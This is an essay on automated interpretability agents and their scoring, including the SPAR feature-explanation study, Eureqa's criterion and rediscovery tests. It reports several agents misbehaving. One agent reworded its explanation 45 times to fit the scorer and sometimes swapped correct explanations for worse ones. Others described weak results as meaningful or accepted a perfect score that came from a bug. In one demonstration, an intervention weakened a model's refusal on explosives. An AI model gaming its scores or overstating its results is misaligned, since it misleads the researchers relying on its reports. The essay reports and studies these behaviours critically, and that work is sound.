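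The neutral images made this an easy test. For a neuron described as responding to intricate masks, GPT-4 suggested Venetian and tribal masks as positive examples and a red bus and a field of flowers as neutral ones. A neuron that responds to any face would probably pass too. Plain masks and unmasked faces would be better controls because they share most of a mask's features. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledged that MAIA still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on small samples. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, that kept the image-editing tool and added self-reflection.

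### Finding and explaining features in language models

InterpAgent, the 2026 system that revised the label for informal French, also chooses which features to study. A supervisor passes requests to two agents. One of them, FeatureFinder, receives groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages, and looks for features that are more active in one group than in the others. It corrects for the number of features it tests and discards small differences. A language model then screens the candidates. It kept 30 of 753 for Germanic languages and 6 of 3,394 for Semitic languages.

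The prompt groups limit what FeatureFinder can find. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on neurons in a small model trained on Python code, where earlier researchers had identified four neurons that help to close quotation marks. FeatureFinder recovered two. It missed a third because that neuron fires on both single and double quotes, which were in separate groups. Comparing code with quotes to code without them could have revealed it.

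The other agent, FeatureExplainer, tests descriptions and proposes changes based on the measures on which they did worst. It can stop early if the same description keeps ranking first, its average rank hardly improves, and new control prompts reveal no more counterexamples. If two different descriptions do about equally well, it reports both. With GPT-4o mini, the whole process took 13 model calls and cost about 0.6 cents per feature, compared with 0.02 cents for a one-shot label.

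FeatureExplainer writes separate prompts for each hypothesis, so it may never test two hypotheses on a prompt where their predictions differ. For the French feature, two of the revised descriptions were almost the same, and both mentioned informal French and technical troubleshooting. The prompts that should have activated the feature under one description did so 2.24 standard deviations more than the controls, while those for the other activated it 0.72 standard deviations less than the controls. Such similar descriptions can hardly differ that much in accuracy, so the prompts probably caused most of the gap.

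A shared set of prompts would be more useful:

| Prompt | Informal French | French | Informal technical talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal French about a broken printer | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Informal French about cooking | Fires | Fires | Does not fire |
| Formal French about a broken printer | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire |
| Informal English about a broken printer | Does not fire | Does not fire | Fires |

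Testing ten prompts of each kind would show which parts of the description are necessary. If the feature fires only on the first kind, all three conditions are necessary, and the longer label is justified.

InterpAgent can also intervene on a feature, although by default the results do not affect the ranking. In one demonstration, it found a direction that was active on prompts about explosives and strongly reversed it in a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. The model's refusal weakened on the target prompt, but the model still refused an unrelated illegal request and followed harmless instructions. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the intervention damaged the model generally. The demonstration used only a few prompts, so it is unclear how widely the result holds.

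*From Input to Output* (2026) makes interventions a regular part of the loop. Its agent, DAFI, keeps three linked hypotheses about each feature: what activates it, what it does to the output, and what role it plays. DAFI can intervene on a feature in passages where the feature is naturally active, then revise whichever hypothesis did badly. It also saves successful strategies for later features. This saves work, but DAFI could also reuse a testing strategy that misses one kind of error.

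The agent that Haklay and colleagues built gives a reason for each experiment, which makes its choices easier to judge. While studying the Mary and John circuit, it proposed a prompt about a company and a client that ends "The company sent a proposal to". The aim was to confirm that a head responds to grammatical roles and not to the idea of giving. But sending a proposal is much like giving something, so both hypotheses predict the same result. Another of its prompts ends "Sarah talked to". Nobody gives anything in that sentence, so it tests the difference much better. (On these circuits, the agent did about as well overall as one-shot labelling.)

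### Whether language models try to refute their ideas

Most of the evidence on this question comes from other kinds of research and from puzzles. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Wason's task, with a wider range of rules, to eleven models, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. Each made more tests that fitted its guess than tests that contradicted it, with ratios of contradicting to fitting tests from 0.14 to 0.72. The models found 6 to 73 percent of the rules within 45 turns.

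Simple instructions helped some of the models. One was to pick a property of the model's last example and try the opposite. Another was to guess two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that do not. With these instructions, the six models that reasoned step by step found 56 percent of the rules on average, up from 42 percent. The other models gained little from trying opposites, and most of them did worse when they had to guess two rules.

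Choosing a good test is of little use if the agent ignores the result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. The tasks included working out a molecule's structure from spectra, the problem that DENDRAL's builders took on in the 1960s. They found these patterns:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
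|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief because a result contradicted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis with several independent kinds of evidence | 7% |

An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to update it, but ignoring evidence is harder to excuse. The exact rates are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models studied, also labelled the steps. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b, and newer models may do better.

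The study also casts doubt on how much an agent can gain from better instructions. The choice between two standard ways of organising the agent accounted for only 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 percent for the model's reasoning ability. In the harder fields, agents shown the start of a successful run did no better, and they improved only after seeing nearly the whole solution. Instructions worked better on Wason's task, perhaps because it is much simpler and requires the model to state a guess on every turn.

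Models can also recognise a contrary result without acting on it. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with exceptions, GPT-5-mini recognised 95 percent of the time that new evidence weakened a conclusion, but revised the conclusion correctly only 20 percent of the time. The bias appeared in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. It almost disappeared in Qwen3-32B when the model reasoned at length before answering.

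*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents given a wrong hypothesis failed in different ways depending on the model. Some retrieved less evidence against the hypothesis, some opened less of what they had retrieved, and some read the evidence and still gave the wrong answer. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

An agent can be just as attached to a negative conclusion. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that announced it had refuted a hypothesis because no model scored above 85 percent on data it had generated. The agent raised the possibility that its artificial data were harder than real data, then dismissed it with three arguments that did not address the point. It was the right objection, and the agent already had evidence for it, because an earlier version of its data, with a stronger signal,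 had produced a score of 100 percent.

*You and Your Research Agent* reports similar habits in Goodfire's interpretability agents, which were "biased toward optimism". They described weak results as meaningful signals and sometimes accepted a perfect score that came from a bug. Goodfire now uses a second model to criticise the experiments during or after the run. In one example, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. This is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison, but a critic that did not propose the hypothesis should be less biased towards it.

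### What to look for in an agent's log

A reader can tell from the log whether the agent tried to find out if it was wrong. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* points out that robot scientists like Adam record everything they do as a by-product of working. MAIA, by contrast, chose which results to log, so an experiment that went badly could be missing from the log. A reader should ask for the full list of tool calls as well as the agent's account of them.

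For head 8.3, a useful log would include entries like these:

| What to look for | Example |
|---|---|
| A rival hypothesis, stated in advance | The head works out the next day. Rival: it copies the day, and later layers do the rest. |
| A predicted outcome for each | With a patch from Friday into a "yesterday was" prompt, the answer moves to Saturday if the head works out the next day, and to Thursday if it copies. |
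| Negative examples | Prompts with no day or month, on which the head should do nothing |
| Contrastive examples | The original prompt with only "Anna" added |
| Abandoned hypotheses, with reasons | Dropped "works out the next day", because Thursday rose from 0.02 to 0.45 and Saturday did not move. |

The entry for a prediction should come before the tool call that tests it, because a language model can easily write a "prediction" that fits a result it has already seen. The prediction should also be specific enough to fail, unlike "the output will change", which is true of almost any patch that has an effect.

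A log with no abandoned hypotheses can be a bad sign, but the agent's first guess may simply have been right. The reader can check whether any of the experiments could have ruled out that guess, and can look for objections that the agent raised and then dismissed without testing them, as the agent with the artificial data did.

If the log has no rival hypothesis, the reader can write one and check the existing experiments for a result that the rival would not have predicted. Sometimes the agent has already run a test that distinguishes the two hypotheses but hasn't noticed. If it hasn't run one, a single patch may be enough.

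## What the explanation's score measures

Researchers usually judge an explanation by a score. In the imaginary run, the description of head 8.3 predicted 22 of 24 prompts correctly, but the rival description would have scored just as well. Eureqa, the equation-finding program from 2009, had a similar problem, which simple algebra shows.

### How Eureqa scored its formulas

*Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) describes how Eureqa starts with random formulas that combine variables, constants and operations such as addition and sine. It then alters some formulas at random, combines parts of others, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. The hardest case in the paper, a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, took more than a day on 32 processor cores.

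The program was meant to find quantities like energy, which stay the same while the pendulum swings. It couldn't simply look for formulas with a constant value, because infinitely many formulas are constant or nearly constant whatever the data. For example, sin²*x* + cos²*x* is always 1, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + *x*²) always lies between 4.56 and 4.57.

They therefore required a formula to predict how the variables change together. Suppose a point moves round a circle of radius 5 and has reached *x* = 3, *y* = 4. In the next small step, *x* changes by −4/3 times as much as *y*. This ratio, Δ*x*/Δ*y*, comes from the data. A candidate formula *f* gives its own ratio:

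(∂*f*/∂*y*) / (∂*f*/∂*x*)

Here ∂*f*/∂*x* is the rate at which *f* changes when only *x* changes. For *x*² + *y*² the ratio is 8/6, or 4/3, which matches the data apart from the sign, and the method allowed for either sign. For sin²*x* + cos²*x* both rates are zero, so the ratio is undefined. For 4.56 + 1/(100 + *x*²) the ratio is 0, which does not match the data.

Accuracy alone would still favour very long formulas, since a long enough one can fit any set of points. Eureqa therefore reported about ten formulas, the most accurate at each length, and measured accuracy on data held out of the search. For the double pendulum, accuracy jumped at 32 symbols, and formulas almost twice as long were only slightly better. The 32-symbol formula was the pendulum's energy. Schmidt and Lipson picked the final formula from each list by hand, and report that the one where accuracy jumped was an exact law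 in all their experiments.

The law the program found also depended on the recordings. When it received only fast, chaotic motion, it returned conservation of angular momentum, which is simpler than the energy law but only approximately true for this pendulum. It found the exact energy law when it also received recordings of slow swings.

### A criterion that every formula passes

The circle has two variables, and the double pendulum has four (two angles and two speeds). For systems like the pendulum, *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009) gives a different version of the criterion, in which changing one variable also changes a second. In *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, Hillar and Sommer (2012) proved that every formula passes this version perfectly.

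Let *r* be the measured ratio Δ*x*/Δ*y*. The two rates of change become:

- for *y*: ∂*f*/∂*y* + *r* × ∂*f*/∂*x*
- for *x*: ∂*f*/∂*x* + (1/*r*) × ∂*f*/∂*y*

The first is always *r* times the second, so dividing one by the other gives *r* whatever the formula is. If *r* is 5, a formula with ∂*f*/∂*x* = 2 and ∂*f*/∂*y* = 3 gives 13/2.6 = 5, and a formula with derivatives of 7 and 1 gives 36/7.2 = 5. Changing the sign doesn't make the result depend on the formula.

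The supplement works through this calculation for the double pendulum's energy, gets the measured ratio, and presents the match as confirmation, but a nonsense formula would also have matched. Hillar and Sommer also applied the published criterion to Schmidt and Lipson's recordings of a simple oscillator, and all the formulas they compared got the same score.

Eureqa found correct laws, so it probably used a different criterion in practice. Hillar and Sommer think it used the simple ratio from the circle example, applied to pairs of variables. For a position and its speed, a formula gets a perfect score when it satisfies an equation that follows from Hamilton's equations, which relate a system's energy to its motion. They concluded that the criterion already had knowledge of physics built into it, and that Schmidt and Lipson were wrong to say the program found its laws "without any prior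 knowledge about physics".

This objection is stronger for the double pendulum than for a single pendulum. With one position and one speed, the equation means only that the formula stays constant during the motion, which is the property the search was meant to find. With more variables, the equation holds for each pair separately only because of Hamilton's equations.

Even the simple ratio cannot single out the energy, because if a formula *H* passes, so does *H*² or almost any other function of *H*. On the circle, for example, (*x*² + *y*²)² gives the same ratio as *x*² + *y*² because the extra factor cancels. The preference for short formulas separates them, so the score and the length limit together produced the familiar law.

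The journal *Science* rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. The bibliography entry for an earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), lists a rebuttal by Schmidt. A rebuttal could clarify which criterion the program used, but the published criterion would still accept every formula.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Scores for neural network explanations usually depend on a second language model, the scorer, which reads the explanation and uses it to make predictions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compare several kinds, of which these are the most common:

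- Simulation is the method from OpenAI's 2023 project. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations on each token.
- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

To see how the choice of score matters, suppose a feature fires on deadlines, and most strongly on deadlines that name a day of the week. Here are its activations on ten sentences, with the predictions that follow from three descriptions:

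| Sentence | Activation | "Days of the week" | "Deadlines that name a day" | "Deadlines" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The report is due by Friday. | 9 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| 2. Submit the form before Tuesday. | 8 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| 3. Applications close on Monday. | 7 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| 4. Please reply by noon. | 3 | – | – | Fires |
| 5. Pay the rent by the first of the month. | 2 | – | – | Fires |
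| 6. We went swimming on Sunday. | 0 | Fires | – | – |
| 7. The bridge crosses a river. | 0 | – | – | – |
| 8. She plays the violin. | 0 | – | – | – |
| 9. Copper conducts heat well. | 0 | – | – | – |
| 10. The soup needs salt. | 0 | – | – | – |

"Days of the week" misses sentences 4 and 5 and wrongly includes sentence 6. It gets seven of the ten right, so its detection score is 70 percent.

Simulation normally works token by token, but one number per sentence is enough to show the calculation. Let *a* be the actual activation and *p* the prediction, with 1 for "fires" and 0 otherwise. The correlation is

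Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

where *ā* and *p̄* are the averages, here 2.9 and 0.4. For "days of the week" this comes to 12.4 / √(122.9 × 2.4), or 0.72. The same calculations for the other descriptions give:

| Description | Detection, all ten sentences | Simulation, all ten sentences | Detection without sentences 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 70% | 0.72 | 100% |
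| Deadlines that name a day | 80% | 0.95 | 100% |
| Deadlines | 100% | 0.83 | 100% |

Detection scores the correct description highest. Simulation scores the narrower one highest, because the strong activations dominate the correlation and a flat prediction of 1 exaggerates the weak ones. A scorer that predicted different strengths could avoid this. Without the weak activations and the near miss (last column), all three descriptions get perfect scores.

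That column resembles the common practice of testing an explanation on the strongest activations and on random text. The appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores were much lower on random text alone, although its features still scored higher than the alternatives. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples were concise and specific but did worse on weaker activations, a problem that a test on the strongest examples would not have revealed.

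Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 explanations. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough to make the scores useful for sorting many labels, but individual scores can still be far off.

One reason is chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (July 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. When they drew a new random sample of activating passages from the same collection, that share, for detection scores, was 18 percent in one model and 7 percent in the other. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict, even though average scores barely changed.

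One study found fuzzing unreliable in every comparison, including one that only paraphrased the explanations, while another found that fuzzing agrees well with human ratings. These results are hard to reconcile, and the studies used different models and samples, so it is safer to report fuzzing together with detection than to rely on either alone.

What the score measures also depends on the model being explained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied a similar check to descriptions of single weights. When the test passages were changed, 85 to 90 percent of the spread in scores persisted in models trained to have few non-zero weights, compared with barely half in an ordinary pretrained model.

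### The SPAR study

In the autumn 2025 round of the research programme SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to build an agent that would explain features better than one-shot labelling does. They first looked for mistakes in labels from Delphi, a widely used one-shot labelling library from the research group EleutherAI.

They reviewed Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, hold up on edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 labels, 19 failed:

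| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | The label listed tokens but missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks. |
| Missed the effect on output | 7 | The feature anticipates a next token related to applications, but the label described only the input. |
| False | 2 | The label said "short substrings", but the feature fires on tokens ending in "u". |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | The label took 89 words to describe a pattern that the reviewers described in 14. |

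They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for each kind of problem. It could write sentences that should or should not activate the feature, change one element of a sentence at a time, and look for counterexamples to its hypothesis. It could also steer the feature, save notes, and score its explanation as it worked. This cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

The agent did correct some of Delphi's mistakes. Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", while the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. But the average scores did not improve. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared both methods on 27 features with explanations by human experts, who could test prompts and steer features themselves:

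| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (one-shot) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score uses a small model to turn the explanation and the passages into lists of numbers, then tests whether the explanation is more similar to the passages that activate the feature. (The study's opening summary gives the experts 58 percent, which is their detection score, next to the averages for the other two.)

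The 2.2-point gap between Delphi and the agent is too small to mean much on 27 features, because scores depend so much on the sample. The experts' gap is much larger and needs an explanation.

The agent's logs show what it did to raise its score. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times seeking a 2 percent improvement, without investigating further. In several runs, it reached a correct explanation partway through, then replaced it with a worse one. It rarely used steering, the tool meant for features that affect the output, because what it learned from steering did not raise its detection or fuzzing score.

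A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several strategies and keeping the highest-scoring explanation. Choosing explanations by score would raise the score even if none of the strategies produced better explanations.

### Whether the experts or the scorer did worse

The simplest reading is that the experts wrote worse explanations. They paid a lot of attention to exceptions, which can make a description vague. For one feature, an expert's explanation described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and it got a detection score of 30.5 percent, worse than guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that this explanation was accurate when they tested it by hand, but they had also set the criteria for the human explanations, so their check was not independent.

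The other possibility is that the scorer could not use accurate explanations if they were complicated. The best evidence is a feature that Delphi described as the phrase "so far". That description scored 97.5 percent on detection, while the expert's, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent. A scorer that applied the expert's description correctly would still mark every passage with "so far". The two added phrases are rare in random text, so they should have caused few false positives. The drop of almost 40 points is therefore more likely to come from the scorer than from the explanation.

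A different problem affected the feature that anticipates words related to applications. The expert described the words it anticipates and scored 55 percent on detection, while Delphi described the input and scored 85.5 percent. Detection measures how well an explanation identifies the passages that activate a feature, so a correct description of the feature's effect on the output gets little credit. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the features they examined are of this kind.

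The embedding scores also support the second reading, but only weakly. The experts were only 1.6 points behind on this measure, which does not require a language model to apply a rule. But the score mostly reflects whether the topic is right, and its correlation with human ratings was only 0.32 in Paulo and colleagues' comparison.

The scorer was probably wrong on some features, but 27 features and a few published examples are not enough to show how much of the gap it caused. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both sets of automated explanations and also did the scoring, so it may be better at applying explanations written in its own style. A researcher could settle the question by asking people who had not seen the features to apply all three sets of explanations to the same passages. If the experts' explanations scored highest, that would show the problem was the scorer.

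Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features may also limit the scores. The best explanation averaged 91.6 percent when a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's activation, but 76.7 percent when no token accounted for more than a tenth. They call this weak evidence that many features have no clean one-sentence explanation. The difference would also be consistent with a scorer that handles only simple rules well.

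Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring, which is better suited to features that affect the output. They have the target model write text normally and then with the feature strengthened, and test whether a language model can predict the description more easily after reading the second text. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. An agent would have more reason to use steering if its score included a measure like this, or one that required it to predict the answer to a changed prompt.

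### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

A high score should mean that the explanation describes something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the weights of trained language models with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions.

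Fuzzing scores for the random and trained versions were similar in many settings for the larger models, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters. The gap was wider in small models. As a further control, the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

This control suggests why the random networks did so well. A network with random weights still turns the word "Tuesday" into much the same pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "Tuesday". The description "fires on the word Tuesday" is true and easy to score, but it describes the text, not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the fuzzing score did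 not reflect this difference.

The SPAR results also support this, since the features dominated by a single token scored highest. If an agent's best explanations are all of such features, its average score is weak evidence that it has understood the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started each of an autoencoder's features at a random direction and prevented training from moving it far. Descriptions of these features averaged 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The restricted features also did about as well as normal ones when the team used them to edit facts in the model, such as making it place Paris in Japan.

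Calling this version "random" overstates it, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. A stricter version fixed the patterns that make each feature fire, and only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7. The comparison shows that severely restricting what the autoencoder can learn barely changes its results on the usual tests. It does not show that training is useless, and Heap and colleagues add the same caveat to their own result.

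### Incompatible explanations with equal scores

Different explanations can pass the same test, as *H* and *H*² did for Eureqa. *H* and *H*² agree about which motions are possible, but explanations of a network can contradict each other and still pass the same test.

Suppose heads P and Q both copy the name of the day, and the model needs only one of them. A researcher who believes the model relies on P replaces Q's output with its average over many prompts, sees that the model still answers "Wednesday", and reports that P finds the day and Q is irrelevant. A second researcher replaces P's output instead, gets the same answer, and reports the opposite. Both explanations pass the test because the model still works, but both researchers are wrong to call the head they replaced irrelevant. Replacing both heads at once would reveal the mistake, but neither researcher has a reason to try it after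 a successful test.

Van der Ben and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose, first released in 2025, that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random numbers. As with autoencoders of different sizes, accurate labels for each set of features could support different accounts of the model.

Korznikov and colleagues studied this problem by training four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations, built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9 percent of them. Another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but explained about 67 percent of the variance, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. Nobody has a list of the correct directions for real activations, so a researcher using the second autoencoder would have no direct way to notice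 that it had missed almost all of them.

If no available intervention can distinguish two such explanations, it is better to report both, or only the part they share. P and Q share the claim that the model copies the day from the prompt, which is much better supported than either claim about a single head.

### How to check a score

An agent's score is easier to interpret alongside its score on a random network. The researcher randomises the target model's weights, trains a new autoencoder on the result, and runs the same agent with the same scorer. If the descriptions average 84 percent for the real model and 80 percent for the random one, most of the 84 percent reflects patterns present without any learning. For a single explanation, the researcher can use less compute by comparing its score with that of the description "fires on the word X", where X is the token that activates the feature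 most often. An explanation that mentions something more abstract should score higher than this description.

The test passages should include some that activate the feature only weakly. Paulo and colleagues sorted each feature's activating passages into ten groups by strength and took ten passages from each. Reporting each group's score separately is even better, because a description that gets 98 percent on the strongest group and 55 percent on the weakest is probably too narrow, like "deadlines that name a day". The passages that don't activate the feature should include some near misses, as the swimming sentence shows.

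Some passages should also stay hidden from the agent until the end. The SPAR agent could score each draft, so it could fit its explanations to the scorer and to the test passages. A final test on new passages shows how much of the improvement was specific to the old ones. It won't show whether the agent has learned to write in a style that the scorer rates highly, so it helps to have a different model or a person give the final score.

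The number of attempts matters because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose an agent writes 45 versions that all have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and scores each on 100 new passages. The best one will score about 88 percent on average. A simple correction is

corrected score = best score − *s* × √(2 ln *m*)

where *m* is the number of attempts and *s* is the typical random error of one score, here 4 percentage points. For one attempt the correction is zero. For 45 attempts it is 11 points, which is a little harsher than the average effect of luck. The correction can be smaller if the agent scored every version on the same passages, because similar versions then get similar scores.

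A single final test on hidden passages makes this correction unnecessary. But if the agent sees the result, revises its explanation and takes the test again, those passages are no longer hidden, and the correction must count each retest as another attempt.

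## Whether the system found the answer or already knew it

In the imaginary run, the agent called head 8.3 a "successor head", a name that was probably in a paper its language model was trained on. A description can pass every test on hidden passages even if it came from memory rather than the experiments. Older discovery programs could not read papers, but the people who built them usually knew the answer in advance.

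### What a rediscovery is worth

A rediscovery test judges a system by whether it reproduces a known result. Most of the evidence for early discovery programs came from such tests. BACON found Kepler's third law, Meta-DENDRAL reproduced published rules before it found new ones, and the first yeast robot identified gene functions that biologists already knew. These tests are quick because anyone can compare the output with the known answer, while checking a new claim may take years. Haklay and colleagues note that rediscovery tests are also common for today's research agents, in fields from machine learning to astrophysics.

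A program that cannot find a known law in good data is unlikely to find a new law of the same kind, so a failure is informative. A success shows that the system can get from a particular input to a particular answer, but not how much help it had. BACON's help was in the tables its builders prepared, and critics could point to it column by column. A language model can draw on help from its training text without leaving a trace in the log, and outsiders usually cannot search that text. Later models are also more likely to have seen the answer in training. A result published in 2024 was a fair test for a model trained in 2023, but it may not be for one trained in 2026.

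The value of a match therefore depends on how often the system would have given the same answer without any evidence. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this for formulas. They gave each model the names, units and typical ranges of the variables but no data, and asked for the formula five times. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three answers had the published form. GPT-6 recalled 76.0 percent of a standard set of textbook physics equations, but only 33.9 percent of the formulas in 118 problems taken from current research. Some of these answers may have been guesses from the units rather than memories, but the model did not need data for either.

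Suppose an agent that uses its data well gets 90 percent of formulas right. It is then only 1.2 times as likely to get a textbook equation right as an agent that ignores the data and answers from memory, so a right answer is little evidence that the agent used the data. For the research formulas the ratio is 2.7, which makes a right answer stronger but still modest evidence.

### Disguised formulas

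Many current tests build on a benchmark from 2025. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, first had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, propose formulas for 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Its error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests that it recognised the equations. The team then disguised formulas in two ways:

- They solved a known equation for a different variable. For example, the formula for kinetic energy, *E* = ½*mv*², could become *v* = √(2*E*/*m*). This gave 111 problems, after the team had removed those that a language model could solve without data.
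- They combined familiar terms with invented ones. In a chemical reaction, the usual −*kA* might appear together with *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴). This gave 128 problems.

The best method found the right form for 31.5 percent of the rearranged equations. For the formulas with invented terms, the best result in any field was 28.1 percent, from a different method in materials science. The rearranged equations were harder than originals of the same length, so the difference probably comes from the models' familiarity with the originals. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the scores would be higher now. In August, *AutoSR* (2026) reported recovering all six of the rearranged equations it tried, but six chosen problems are too few to give a success rate.

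Rearranging a known equation also does little to hide it, because a model that remembers the original needs only some algebra to get the new form. *A-SR* (2026) warns that rearranged equations can keep recognisable patterns, and *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) leaves them out for a similar reason. Using three small open models, the latter paper's method found the right form for 10 to 13 percent of the formulas with invented terms.

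Another remedy is to hide what the variables mean. *LLM-ACES* (2026) recommends neutral labels such as *x*₀ and *x*₁, after its method recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations exactly. Exact recovery alone is weak evidence of recall, since a successful search would produce the same equations.

Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, measured what the names contribute, and found a different problem with the invented terms. They wrote a simple program that builds a formula by adding up to five terms, each time choosing the one that reduces the error most. They then changed where the terms came from:

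| Source of the terms | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of powers, exponentials, sines and similar functions | 77.7% |
| Language model that sees the variables' names and the field | 49.8% |
| Language model that sees neither | 41.1% |
| Fixed list and language model (with names) together | 77.3% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% |
| Powers, products and language model (with names) together | 58.1% |

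A task counted as solved if more than 95 percent of the test predictions were within 1 percent of the true value. The best published method that used a language model solved 63.6 percent of the tasks, fewer than the fixed list, which did not use the variables' meanings. The benchmark was built to prevent models from recalling whole formulas, and it does. But the parts of the formulas are so common that a high score does not show that the language model contributed any scientific knowledge. The model's suggestions helped only when the list lacked the necessary functions.

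### Altered laws

A more drastic test changes the law itself. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes one such test, NewtonBench, which has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. An altered law might, for example, make gravity weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2, so a model that gives the textbook law gets it wrong.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, paired each real law with an altered version that used the same variables. Some of the laws are classics. Others come from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Here is how often GPT-6 Astra gave the exact formula after seeing four observations:

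| Task | Real law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Classic laws, no candidates given | 66.7% | 0% |
| Classic laws, both versions given as candidates | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| Recent laws, no candidates given | 20.8% | 9.7% |
| Recent laws, both versions given as candidates | 38.9% | 37.5% |

With no observations at all, its predictions for the classic laws already scored 0.639 on average, where 1 is perfect.

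In the second row, where the model saw both versions, it accepted the altered law at least as readily as the real one. This suggests that the drop from 66.7 percent to zero did not come from the model holding on to the textbook law regardless of the data. Four observations are seldom enough to work out an unfamiliar formula, though they can be enough to fill in the constants of a known one.

The altered laws may also be harder in themselves. The model did 11 percentage points better on the real recent laws than on the altered ones, though it should not have read either version. The gap for the classic laws was 67 points, so familiarity probably explains a good part of the success on them. The comparison is rough because the team altered the two collections in different ways.

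The model's explanations hid much of this failure. On the altered classic laws, where it never found the exact formula, its explanations still scored 0.764 out of 1. (The judge was GPT-6 Astra itself.)

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on their research problems, adding new structure to the published formulas and letting the models request data from a simulator. The models recovered at least the published part of the law 92 percent of the time on the 11 problems whose formulas all fourteen could recall, and 61 percent of the time on the 46 whose formulas none could recall. They recovered the whole altered law only 12 to 13 percent of the time, however well known the original was, though GPT-6 did so 42 percent of the time. All fourteen models recovered the familiar form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, but none recovered the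 whole altered version.

A test that alters a law usually still helps the system by supplying the variables that matter, as BACON's builders did. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) points out that real breakthroughs often depend on working out what those variables are.

### Six published circuits

Interpretability has its own rediscovery tests. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that researchers had already explained. The researchers had sorted each circuit's components into groups with the same function:

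| Task | What the model has to predict | Target model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
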